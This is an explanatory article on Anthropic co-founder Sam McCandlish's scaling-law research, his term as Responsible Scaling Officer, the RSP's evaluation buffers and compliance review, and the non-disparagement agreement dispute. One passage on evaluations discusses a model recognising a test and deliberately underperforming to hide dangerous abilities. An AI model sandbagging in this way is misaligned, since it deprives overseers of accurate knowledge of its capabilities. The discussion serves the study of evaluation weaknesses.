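# Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer

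## McCandlish's career and the research on scaling laws

Sam McCandlish is a theoretical physicist turned machine-learning researcher and one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. From about September 2023 to October 2024, McCandlish was also Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for ensuring that the company followed its own policy on catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic has published little about what McCandlish did in the role. The public evidence consists of research papers, policy documents, company reports and a few statements, and much of it concerns the office or the company more than McCandlish.

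The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It addressed catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are tiers of required safety and security measures that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an online archive of AI rules, then-current models needed ASL-2 measures, while ASL-3 was for models with riskier abilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could build them but could not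 yet meet the measures for their level. Reports under the RSP go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up to share in its governance. By the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market flotation, the trustees had general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

### From physics to Anthropic

McCandlish (2012) described this early period in a short profile for the US Department of Energy, which was then supporting McCandlish as a fellow. McCandlish came from Pittsburgh, had earned a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics and a master's in physics at Brandeis University, and was about to start a doctorate in high-energy theory at Stanford. Student projects had covered quantum field theory, the early universe, gravitational microlensing (during a summer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics)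 and active matter, the collective behaviour of self-propelled particles. McCandlish wrote of an interest in basic physical laws "and their emergent properties". The later work on neural networks similarly looked for a simple regularity in a system with too many parts to follow individually, but the connection is only suggestive because nothing in the profile concerns machine learning.

The evidence for the next few years is thinner. According to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, an unsigned profile on a site that collects company org charts, McCandlish completed the Stanford doctorate with research on quantum gravity and tensor networks, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Boston University. The profile also lists McCandlish as a research lead at OpenAI, working on its AI Safety team and building a group to study "the science and scaling of ML". Parts of the profile are clearly out of date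 (the Boston fellowship is in the present tense, alongside the Anthropic job), so McCandlish's papers are a better guide to dates. McCandlish did the research for a December 2018 paper as an OpenAI Fellow and listed an OpenAI address on another in January 2020.

Anthropic was founded in 2021. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, lists McCandlish among them, with Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Christopher Olah. Several of them had already been working together for years. Kaplan, who later succeeded McCandlish as RSO, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were co-authors of both of the papers for which McCandlish is best known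 as a researcher.

### The gradient noise scale

Training a neural network takes many small steps. At each step, a program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts. It then computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss fastest. Many chips can split the work on one batch, so an engineer with more chips can use bigger batches and finish training in fewer steps, but only up to a point. In 2018 researchers had little way to predict where that point lay. They had found, largely by trial and error, that they could train image classifiers with batches of tens of thousands of examples and an agent for the video game Dota 2 with batches of over a million.

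McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed that a single measurable number, the gradient noise scale, roughly predicts the largest useful batch. The reasoning is much like that behind the size of an opinion poll. Each example yields a slightly different gradient, and the program averages them over the batch. If the separate gradients nearly coincide, a small batch already gives the right direction and a larger one wastes computation. If they scatter widely, the average over a small batch is mostly noise, and more examples help a great deal. In its simple form the measure is

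noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where G is the true gradient, the one an engineer would get by averaging over all the data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. The trace, tr(Σ), adds up the variances of all the gradient's components. The formula thus divides the noise by the strength of the signal.

To get from this ratio to a batch size, McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss near the network's current parameters by a quadratic function and asked how much a single step could lower it, given the best possible step size. Averaging over a batch of B examples shrinks the covariance from Σ to Σ/B. Put that into the quadratic, minimise, and the answer is

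improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + noise scale / B)

Suppose the noise scale is 9,000. A batch of 1,000 then gets 10 per cent of the largest possible improvement per step, and a batch of 2,000 gets 18 per cent, so doubling the computation nearly doubles the improvement. A batch of 9,000 gets exactly half. A batch of 81,000 gets 90 per cent, and doubling it adds less than five points for twice the computation. The returns diminish gradually, and the noise scale marks where they begin to level off.

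The derivation actually gives a slightly more complicated noise scale, tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG), where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in each direction. This reduces to the simple formula only if the curvature is the same in all directions. The three researchers called that assumption unrealistic but used the simple formula for most of their measurements, because it takes much less computation and the two versions usually differed by only a small constant factor. They also wrote that the derivation as a whole rests on "many unfounded assumptions", so its justification had to come from experiment.

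They also extended the argument from one step to a whole training run. Let S be the number of steps a run takes to reach some target performance and E the number of examples it uses, and let S_min and E_min be the smallest possible values of each. The prediction is

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

so that saving steps costs examples and the other way round. The ratio E_min / S_min defines the critical batch size, which should come out close to the noise scale averaged over the run. If a task needs at least 100 million examples and at least 10,000 steps, the critical batch is 10,000 examples, and training at that size takes 20,000 steps and 200 million examples. That is double the minimum on both counts, which is often a sensible bargain between time and money.

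The tests covered eight tasks, including recognising images (ImageNet and three smaller collections), predicting text, and playing Atari games and Dota 2. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a post by the same three authors, explains that they trained at many batch sizes on each task, retuned the learning rate each time, and compared the speed-up with the one the noise scale predicted. The noise scale predicted the largest usable batch size to within about an order of magnitude. This was imprecise but still useful, because the best batch sizes differed between tasks by a factor of more than 10,000. The noise scale also typically rose tenfold or more during training, and it was larger for harder tasks. OpenAI concluded that harder problems and better models would be able to use more hardware at once, which removed one possible limit on the growth of AI training.

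### The scaling laws

The 2018 work shows how to use computation quickly, but not how much better a model becomes with more of it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues answered that question in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) for programs that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They worked mainly with Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and trained them on WebText2, a set of 20.3 million web documents linked in upvoted Reddit posts. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

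The shape of the network turned out to matter very little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Sheer scale mattered, and it did so with a regularity that surprised many people in the field. When neither of the other two factors was holding the model back, the loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, data and compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. For parameters, for example,

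loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. The constant on top depends on how the text is cut into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is what counts, because it fixes how much a given increase in scale buys.

| What grows | Conditions | Exponent | Doubling multiplies the loss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Plenty of data, training until progress stops | 0.076 | 0.95 |
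| Training data | Large model, training stops once loss on unseen text stops falling | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| Compute | Plenty of data, best model size, small enough batches | 0.050 | 0.97 |

These exponents are small. Quadrupling the compute multiplies the loss by 4^−0.05, or about 0.93. A loss of 3.0 nats (the natural-logarithm unit the researchers used) would fall to 2.8, and the probability the model gives the correct next token, taken as a geometric average, would rise from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 16. Halving the loss through compute alone would take 2^20 times as much, or roughly a million times, if the law held that far. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending at the top of their range, but they pointed out that the loss must level off somewhere because nobody can predict human text perfectly.

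Such modest gains were valuable because they were predictable. A laboratory could train a set of small, cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger model before paying to train it. It could also roughly forecast the final loss of a single training run from the early part of that run.

The compute law relies on the 2018 paper. Most of the runs used the same batch size of about half a million tokens, which was too large to use compute efficiently for some models at some stages of training. Kaplan and colleagues therefore measured the critical batch size and used it to estimate the minimum compute each run needed. A run at exactly the critical batch size, for instance, counts for half its actual compute. The trend was cleaner after this correction, and the exponent of 0.050 comes from the corrected version. They also found that, as the earlier theory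 had predicted, the critical batch size depended on the loss a model had reached and not directly on the model's size.

The same fits gave a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. Larger models reached a given loss with fewer tokens, so the most compute-efficient way to reach a low loss was to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving. Under this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and increase the data only about twofold, because the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute.

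The contribution note reads "Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research", and a footnote marks the two as equal contributors. The note lists specific tasks for nearly everyone else. Tom Henighan ran the experiments on LSTMs, an older type of network that fell behind Transformers on the later tokens of a passage. Other colleagues built the Transformer code and the datasets, and Dario Amodei gave guidance throughout. Because the note doesn't divide the work between Kaplan and McCandlish, crediting either of them with a particular equation would be guesswork. It is reasonable to suspect that McCandlish contributed heavily to the batch-size analysis, since he was first author of the 2018 paper, but Kaplan co-wrote that paper too.

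*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), published later that year, found similar curves for images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematical problems, this time with a constant added to the power law for the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. McCandlish is the last of its 19 authors. The last place often goes to the person who supervised a project, but machine learning papers don't follow this custom consistently enough to establish that he supervised this one.

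Of the two papers' findings, the advice on dividing a compute budget has held up least well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported results from over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, clearly beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget, using four times the data. Recent teaching keeps the idea of a scaling law but treats the particular curves more cautiously. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents them as functions fitted to test data, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) include the warning that the power law may bend at high compute and "may not hold universally".

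This research prepared McCandlish well for one part of the RSO post but hardly at all for the rest. Someone who could forecast a model's loss from its training compute was well placed to judge when a new model had moved far enough beyond the last one to need fresh tests, a judgement that the RSP ties to a measure called effective compute. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so a fall of 7 per cent does not show whether a model has become able to help someone make a pathogen, and neither paper provides a way to find out. McCandlish was thinking about safety early on. The 2018 post for OpenAI ends with the argument that predictable growth in training compute "emphasizes the urgency of research into making sure such systems are safe", and that policymakers should learn to use such measures to anticipate what future systems will be like. The Org also lists McCandlish on OpenAI's AI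 Safety team, but describes no duties there beyond research. The papers are good evidence of expertise in predicting the effects of scale, but they contain no evidence that McCandlish had ever checked a company's compliance with a rule, handled a complaint from its staff or held back a product on grounds of risk.

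## The officer's duties and the company's reports on the first year

Version 1.0 of the RSP covers the officer in three sentences, the seventh of eight "procedural commitments". The officer was to be a member of staff responsible for making sure that Anthropic carried out its commitments properly. The officer had to report on progress to the board and the LTBT every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and sooner if something failed badly. The clause does not name anyone, and only Anthropic's later statements connect it with McCandlish.

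The duty was broad because the commitments covered nearly everything else in the document. Anthropic had to require similar safety measures in its contracts with companies that distribute Claude, share test results promptly with the board and the trustees, and manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Version 1.0 gave the officer much narrower powers, with no vote on releasing a model and no authority to stop a training run. Under its plan for a model that turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights (the files that hold the trained model) and call together "stakeholders including" the chief executive and the head of information security to consider deleting them. The plan does not name the officer, although "including" leaves room for others.

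On paper, the first RSO was closer to an internal inspector than to a safety chief with a veto. McCandlish was also a co-founder and, by October 2024, chief technology officer, and those roles may have given him far more influence than the clause did.

### When a model needed new tests

The most technical part of the work was getting the tests done on time. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if the rise came in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. For example, if a new model uses twice the compute of the last one, and better methods make each unit of compute twice as effective, effective compute has risen fourfold and tests are due. Anthropic included the three-month rule because engineers keep improving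 a model after its main training run, with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and better tools.

Testing at intervals has an obvious weakness. A model can do badly enough on one round of tests to look safe, then become dangerous before the next round. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning early, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If danger begins at effective compute T, then

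warning level = T / 6

highest level before the next test = 4 × (T / 6) ≈ 0.67T

The difficult case is a model that sits just below the warning level when staff test it. Training continues, and the next test comes after another fourfold rise, at about 0.67T. That leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger point, T. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. With a fourfold buffer, the next test would come exactly at T, and with a threefold buffer it would come at 1.33T, when the model was already dangerous.

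Nobody knew T. The arithmetic protects people only if the company can show that its tests give a warning at a sixth of T, and Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for this.

If a model set off a warning before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. If staff then decided that the test had been too cautious, they could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise training had to wait until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. Revising the tests is sensible, since early ones are bound to be crude, but a company in a hurry would also prefer that option. The main check was that any amendment needed the board's approval after consultation with the LTBT.

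### Loss as a measure of progress

Anthropic proposed to measure effective compute by tracking how a model's capabilities scaled, using, for example, the loss on a test set. The policy's passage on this links to the 2020 scaling-laws paper that McCandlish and Kaplan led. This is the closest connection between McCandlish's research and the policy, although it does not show that McCandlish wrote the passage.

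Engineers use a scaling law in reverse, measuring the new model's loss and then working out how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach it. With the exponent from the 2020 paper, the sixfold buffer corresponds to a fall in the loss of only about 9 per cent, and an error of 1 per cent in the loss would shift the estimate of effective compute by about 22 per cent. Anthropic's models in 2023 presumably followed a somewhat different curve, but on any curve this flat, small errors in the loss become large errors in effective compute.

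Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, tied the measure of effective compute more closely to dangerous capabilities. It defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the older model with K times as much compute. Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. This partly meets the objection that average loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to whether a model can help with weapons. The company still called the measurement an open research question and said that it might replace the metric. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, and continued to rely on elapsed time for improvements such as fine-tuning because it had no better way to measure them.

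Loss came up again as a safety measure in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which is loss in another mathematical form, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and weighing the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

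*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reply raises two problems with a limit on pretraining. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and in the meantime they could find better ways to train models. As an example of what loss leaves out, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

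Kaplan was discussing a ceiling on development, whereas version 1.0 used loss to decide when to run tests. For both uses, it matters that pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. A jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3 would hardly have changed it, so testing under version 1.0 would have depended on the three-month rule. That makes the rule look more important now than it probably did in 2023.

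McCandlish was still explaining compute figures to the public at this point. Kaplan's article had put the training compute of most of the year's Claude models at no more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a message from McCandlish's X account confirmed that this figure included reinforcement learning.

### The Claude 3 Opus evaluations

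Anthropic ran the first full trial of its testing system on the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. The *Claude 3 Model Card* covers three possible sources of catastrophe: biological knowledge, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. Staff tested a version of Opus, the largest model in the family, that refused fewer requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. They ran several rounds of tests and tried to get better performance out of the model each time.

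| Domain | Kind of test | Warning threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Five practical computing tasks, done without human help | Success in at least 10 per cent of attempts on at least half the tasks | Failed at least three tasks; passed a simplified version of one |
| Biology | Question sets, and a trial with human participants | Non-experts gain more than 25 per cent in accuracy over using Google alone, or the model gains 25 per cent over Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets | Small gain for people using the model without safeguards; below both thresholds |
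| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Success in at least one of five attempts in at least two of six classes of test, and experts judge the work to show a security researcher's intuition | 30 per cent on one task, with substantial hints; below the threshold |

Anthropic found no sign of catastrophic risk and kept all the Claude 3 models at ASL-2. The autonomy result looks fairly solid even though some of the tasks were easier than the versions in the policy, because a model that fails an easy version would also fail the hard one. The small number of attempts is a weakness. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and Anthropic sometimes ran fewer than ten. It stopped early where the model kept failing to make meaningful progress or where further attempts could not change the result, which makes the weakness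 less serious.

The biology results are harder to interpret. In the human trial, people who used the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time than people who had only internet search, while the version with safeguards made no difference. Opus beat Claude 2.1 on a new set of multiple-choice questions but did worse on some experimental tests of biological design, which is odd for a much stronger model. Anthropic took the weaker results as a sign of under-elicitation, meaning the testers had not drawn out everything the model could do. Under-elicitation matters a lot in a system built on early warnings because it makes a model look further from danger than it is.

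Anthropic also published a separate report on these tests, and its forecasts were discussed in the LessWrong thread *anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*. Staff estimated that, with three more months of work on elicitation and no further pretraining, the model had a roughly 30 per cent chance of crossing the warning line for autonomy, a 30 per cent chance of crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 5 per cent chance of crossing the line for cyber. One commenter asked how high such a chance would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. Another commenter, who had contributed to the forecasts, replied that the warning lines were already set well below the level of real danger. This commenter added that tying a pause to the forecasts would distort them, because the forecasters would know that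 a high number could trigger one.

The second commenter's argument is good as long as the buffer exists. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

The model card's account of the tests does not mention the RSO, so it does not show whether McCandlish set the thresholds, argued over them or simply received the results.

### The reporting line and the stress-testing team

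In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2024, Anthropic reported that it had recently set up a way for employees to send the officer anonymous reports of concerns about how the company was carrying out the RSP. Version 1.0 required such a system only as part of reaching ASL-3, so Anthropic had set it up earlier than required.

The arrangement gave the officer a source of information that did not depend on managers. It also sent complaints about how the company was carrying out the policy to the person responsible for carrying it out. An employee with a complaint about the officer would have needed another route, and the company later promised one that led to the board in version 2.0 of the policy.

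In the LessWrong thread, a commenter welcomed the reporting system but asked why Anthropic had not published its details, since a company could announce a reporting policy that was weak in practice. The forecaster replied that a formal document mattered little compared with whether staff saw reporting as a real option, and said that they did. The commenter then suggested that an outside auditor read the policy and publish a verdict. Anthropic later published the policy, and by March 2026 its page of RSP updates linked to it. It is unclear from the May 2024 post whether anyone had used the reporting line, or what McCandlish did with any reports.

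There is better evidence that the internal stress-testing team was active. Anthropic had assigned the team to look for weaknesses in its evaluations, safety measures and execution of the policy. The team's comments on possible under-elicitation in the Claude 3 Opus tests went to the board, and Anthropic summarised them in a report to the US Department of Commerce. So at least one internal criticism reached people above the officer, although the critics were Anthropic employees.

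Anthropic also reported in the post that about 8 per cent of its staff were doing "security-adjacent" work, after what it called a surge of effort. In Version 2.0, it later estimated that the ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees, a range that includes the 2024 figure. "Security-adjacent" is a loose label, and headcount is a poor guide to whether an attacker could steal the weights. Anthropic wrote that the work needed "a high level of central coordination" and that it was building a Responsible Scaling Team and looking for a risk manager. McCandlish was evidently not meant to do the job alone, but Anthropic did not explain in the post how he and the team divided it.

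### The first compliance review

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) reported the company's first review of its own compliance. The announcement mentions three shortfalls, while the longer account on Anthropic's updates page lists four.

In the simplest case, staff finished the latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said they had used the time to improve the tests. The delay mattered less than Anthropic's response, which was to double the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that this would prevent rushed work.

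Another shortfall concerned the autonomy tests. Version 1.0 listed five placeholder tasks, which staff had since replaced with tests the company considered better, but it was unclear whether they also had to amend the policy. The original text defined ASL-3 autonomy as success on half of the listed tasks but elsewhere described them as early warning signs that Anthropic expected to change. A reader could take the 50 per cent mark as either the danger level or a warning some way below it. Such ambiguity makes compliance hard to judge, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company has changed a test or moved a limit.

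Staff had also run some evaluations without standard techniques for improving a model's answers, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step, and best-of-N, in which testers generate several answers and keep the best. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation (failing to draw out a model's full abilities) to be low. That may be right, but anyone misusing a model could try these basic techniques, and the company had already suspected under-elicitation in its biology tests.

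The fourth item, which is absent from the announcement, seems the most important. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". The company said that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Without a known buffer, though, the guarantee in the worked example no longer holds, because nobody can say whether the next test would come at 0.67T or at 1.33T. In its May post, the company had already said it hoped to find smooth scaling laws for dangerous capabilities. McCandlish's research had produced such laws for loss, but the policy needed them for dangerous capabilities, which are much harder to measure.

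In all four cases Anthropic concluded that the safety risk was minimal. This is plausible for the models of 2024, since Opus had fallen well short of most of its thresholds. Anthropic also concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. The second lesson comes close to a criticism of the officer's own function, because the officer's central duty was to ensure that the company kept its commitments. Anthropic did not put it that way, and neither account identifies who carried out the review.

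Outside assessments of version 1.0 are more critical of its flexibility. In May 2025 *Obsolete*, a publication on AI, examined the original text in an article also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It then treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model when its current policy contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so this was within its rules. The episode came after McCandlish had left the post, but it shows how little an officer could secure by enforcing version 1.0 faithfully when the company could later rewrite the commitment.

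The quarterly reports would be the most direct evidence of McCandlish's own judgement. About four fell due between September 2023 and October 2024. Version 1.0 required the officer to send them to the board and the LTBT but did not require their publication. The May 2024 post confirms only that both bodies received regular updates. Anthropic's updates page lists versions of the policy and company notices about it, but no quarterly reports from the officer. The reports would show whether McCandlish told the board about the missing buffer before the October review.

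## McCandlish's own public statements, 2023 and 2024

McCandlish's few published remarks are the best evidence of what he thought about the policy, because the officer's quarterly reports stayed inside the company. He gave an interview when Anthropic released the policy in September 2023, and in the summer of 2024 he posted two comments on LessWrong about the contracts that Anthropic had asked departing staff to sign.

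### The VentureBeat interview

VentureBeat, a technology news site, interviewed McCandlish for its article on the new policy. The article calls him a co-founder and does not mention the officer's post. Although it is friendly launch coverage, nearly everything he said in it concerned the policy's weak points. He described the policy as incomplete and expected Anthropic to revise it as it learned.

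The safety levels are based on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. McCandlish conceded "some level of arbitrariness in drawing boundaries" and said that Anthropic had wanted the levels to roughly match different tiers of risk. Arbitrary limits can still work. A speed limit of 50 is arbitrary too, but it works as long as drivers can't change it after the police have stopped them. The similar danger for Anthropic was that it would decide a threshold had been in the wrong place after a model crossed it, so the procedure for moving thresholds matters more if they are partly arbitrary.

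VentureBeat got the levels wrong, listing four that run from ASL-0 for low risk to ASL-3 for high risk. Version 1.0 of the policy starts at ASL-1, for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess, and leaves ASL-4 and higher levels to be defined later. The error at the top of the scale is more misleading, because a reader of the article would take ASL-3 for the worst case.

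McCandlish also acknowledged that tests may miss abilities that a model conceals. "We can never be totally sure we are catching everything," he said. Better prompts and more attempts can reduce the under-elicitation that Anthropic suspected in its Claude 3 tests, but they might not help if a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Using a version that refuses fewer requests doesn't solve this either, because it can still deliberately give bad answers.

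The sixfold safety buffer does not protect against this case, because a model that deliberately scored low might not trigger a warning even at the danger point. In the article, McCandlish treats such concealment as a possibility and gives no example.

### Board approval and the problem of self-testing

McCandlish said that because Anthropic both releases models and tests them for safety, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". As a safeguard, he pointed to the rule that the board must approve every change to the policy. He admitted that this requirement could slow the response to a new safety concern, but thought it necessary to avoid bias.

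The rule blocks one way of acting on the temptation. If the policy requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds at half of a set of dangerous tasks, staff who want to release a model that scored 55 per cent cannot quietly raise the threshold to 60. But they could get the same result by using weaker prompts, making fewer attempts, or picking tasks the model is bad at, perhaps without changing the policy. The omitted prompting techniques and replaced autonomy tasks that came up in the October 2024 compliance review don't show bad faith, but such decisions determine how hard a test is, and a board that votes only on amendments may never see them.

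The board was also part of the company it was checking. In mid-2024 its members included Dario and Daniela Amodei, both co-founders. A LessWrong commenter wrote that summer that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had selected another member, Jay Kreps, and that investors had probably selected a fourth, Yasmin Razavi. The policy also required Anthropic to consult the trust on amendments, but opinions differed on how much the trust could do. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a LessWrong post, doubted that it would be a meaningful check in practice.

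Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The same commenter thought the board could therefore dismiss the chief executive for the public good, even at great cost to shareholders, and win in court if it had used a reasonable process. If that is right, the directors had plenty of legal freedom to put safety first. A lack of information was more likely to hinder them, since they depended on staff to tell them how well the tests had worked.

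Outside testers would address that problem directly. In a podcast episode that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded with Anthropic's Nick Joseph in May 2024, the host called responsible scaling policies a solid step forward but said that external groups or auditors would eventually have to operate them, under legislation. Anthropic took a step in this direction in September 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that outside evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This was three years after McCandlish had described the problem and nearly two years after he had left the post.

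### The non-disparagement agreements

The LessWrong comments arose from a scandal at OpenAI. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign (quoted in Willison, 2024). It forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

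The secrecy made the practice very hard to see from outside, because a former employee who says nothing critical may be content or may be under a contract that also forbids mentioning the contract. OpenAI then emailed some former employees to release them, but *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a proposal on LessWrong, pointed out that few had publicly confirmed their release, so the emails had probably not gone to everyone. It suggested inviting former staff who were free of such obligations to say so in public, so that silence from the others would be informative.

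Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then wrote, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity, as OpenAI had, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

McCandlish replied as an "Anthropic cofounder". The reply and a shorter second comment are on a LessWrong page titled *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. Because the account was new and unverified, someone added a note that Jack Clark, another co-founder, had confirmed on X that the first comment was Anthropic's official position. The ID number of Clark's post encodes its date, 4 July 2024, so the first comment went up that day or shortly before.

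In the first comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, and that nobody had risked losing such equity by criticising the company. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had since decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". The company would not enforce the agreements against signatories who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

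Nobody in the exchange produced a counterexample on equity. The promise not to enforce covered only safety concerns, so it was narrower than it first looked. A former employee who thought Anthropic treated its staff badly, for example, could not rely on it. Neel Nanda, who had signed such an agreement, asked whether the company intended to keep enforcing the rest. Another commenter asked why Anthropic had disclosed this only after Habryka wrote about it, rather than in May, when the OpenAI news made it natural to do so. By McCandlish's account, the company began changing its contracts two weeks after that news, but it said nothing publicly for another month.

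### The dispute over "unclear"

Habryka objected most strongly to the claim that earlier agreements had been unclear, and asked whether it was "a straightforward lie". The agreements Habryka knew of plainly barred the signer from mentioning the non-disparagement clause. Habryka asked McCandlish to explain what the claim meant.

In the second comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said everyone was now free to talk about having signed one, whether or not a confidentiality clause had previously stopped them. He added that the company would keep to its own obligations under such agreements, some of which bind both sides, and gave a human resources address for anyone with concerns. Habryka replied that this did not answer the question and asked for a plain, on-the-record statement that Anthropic had asked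 at least some employees to sign confidential agreements. There were no further posts from McCandlish's account.

*Neel Nanda's Shortform* is the best evidence on the wording. Nanda worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and signed a separation agreement in return for cash. One clause barred each side from making "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, with exceptions for legally protected whistleblowing and for reports to the police or regulators. Another clearly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Nanda had no equity to lose, which fits McCandlish's first claim. Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement. After the thread began, Nanda asked for a release from both clauses and got it.

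Nanda is broadly a fan of the company and open to working there again, which makes the account harder to dismiss. But the account doesn't show how common the agreements were. Another former employee, who left in June 2023, reported never being offered one, and a commenter noted that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss.

Whether McCandlish's sentence was false depends partly on the word "some". One commenter, a startup founder, reported that both severance templates supplied to the business contained a non-disparagement clause and a general confidentiality clause. In the example the commenter posted, the confidentiality clause covers the terms of the whole letter without singling out the ban on criticism, so a person could sign it without noticing that the ban was also secret. If Anthropic had used similar letters, "unclear" would be a generous but defensible word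 for them. As a description of the agreements Habryka was complaining about, it was misleading, and McCandlish's second comment in effect withdrew the implication without quite admitting this.

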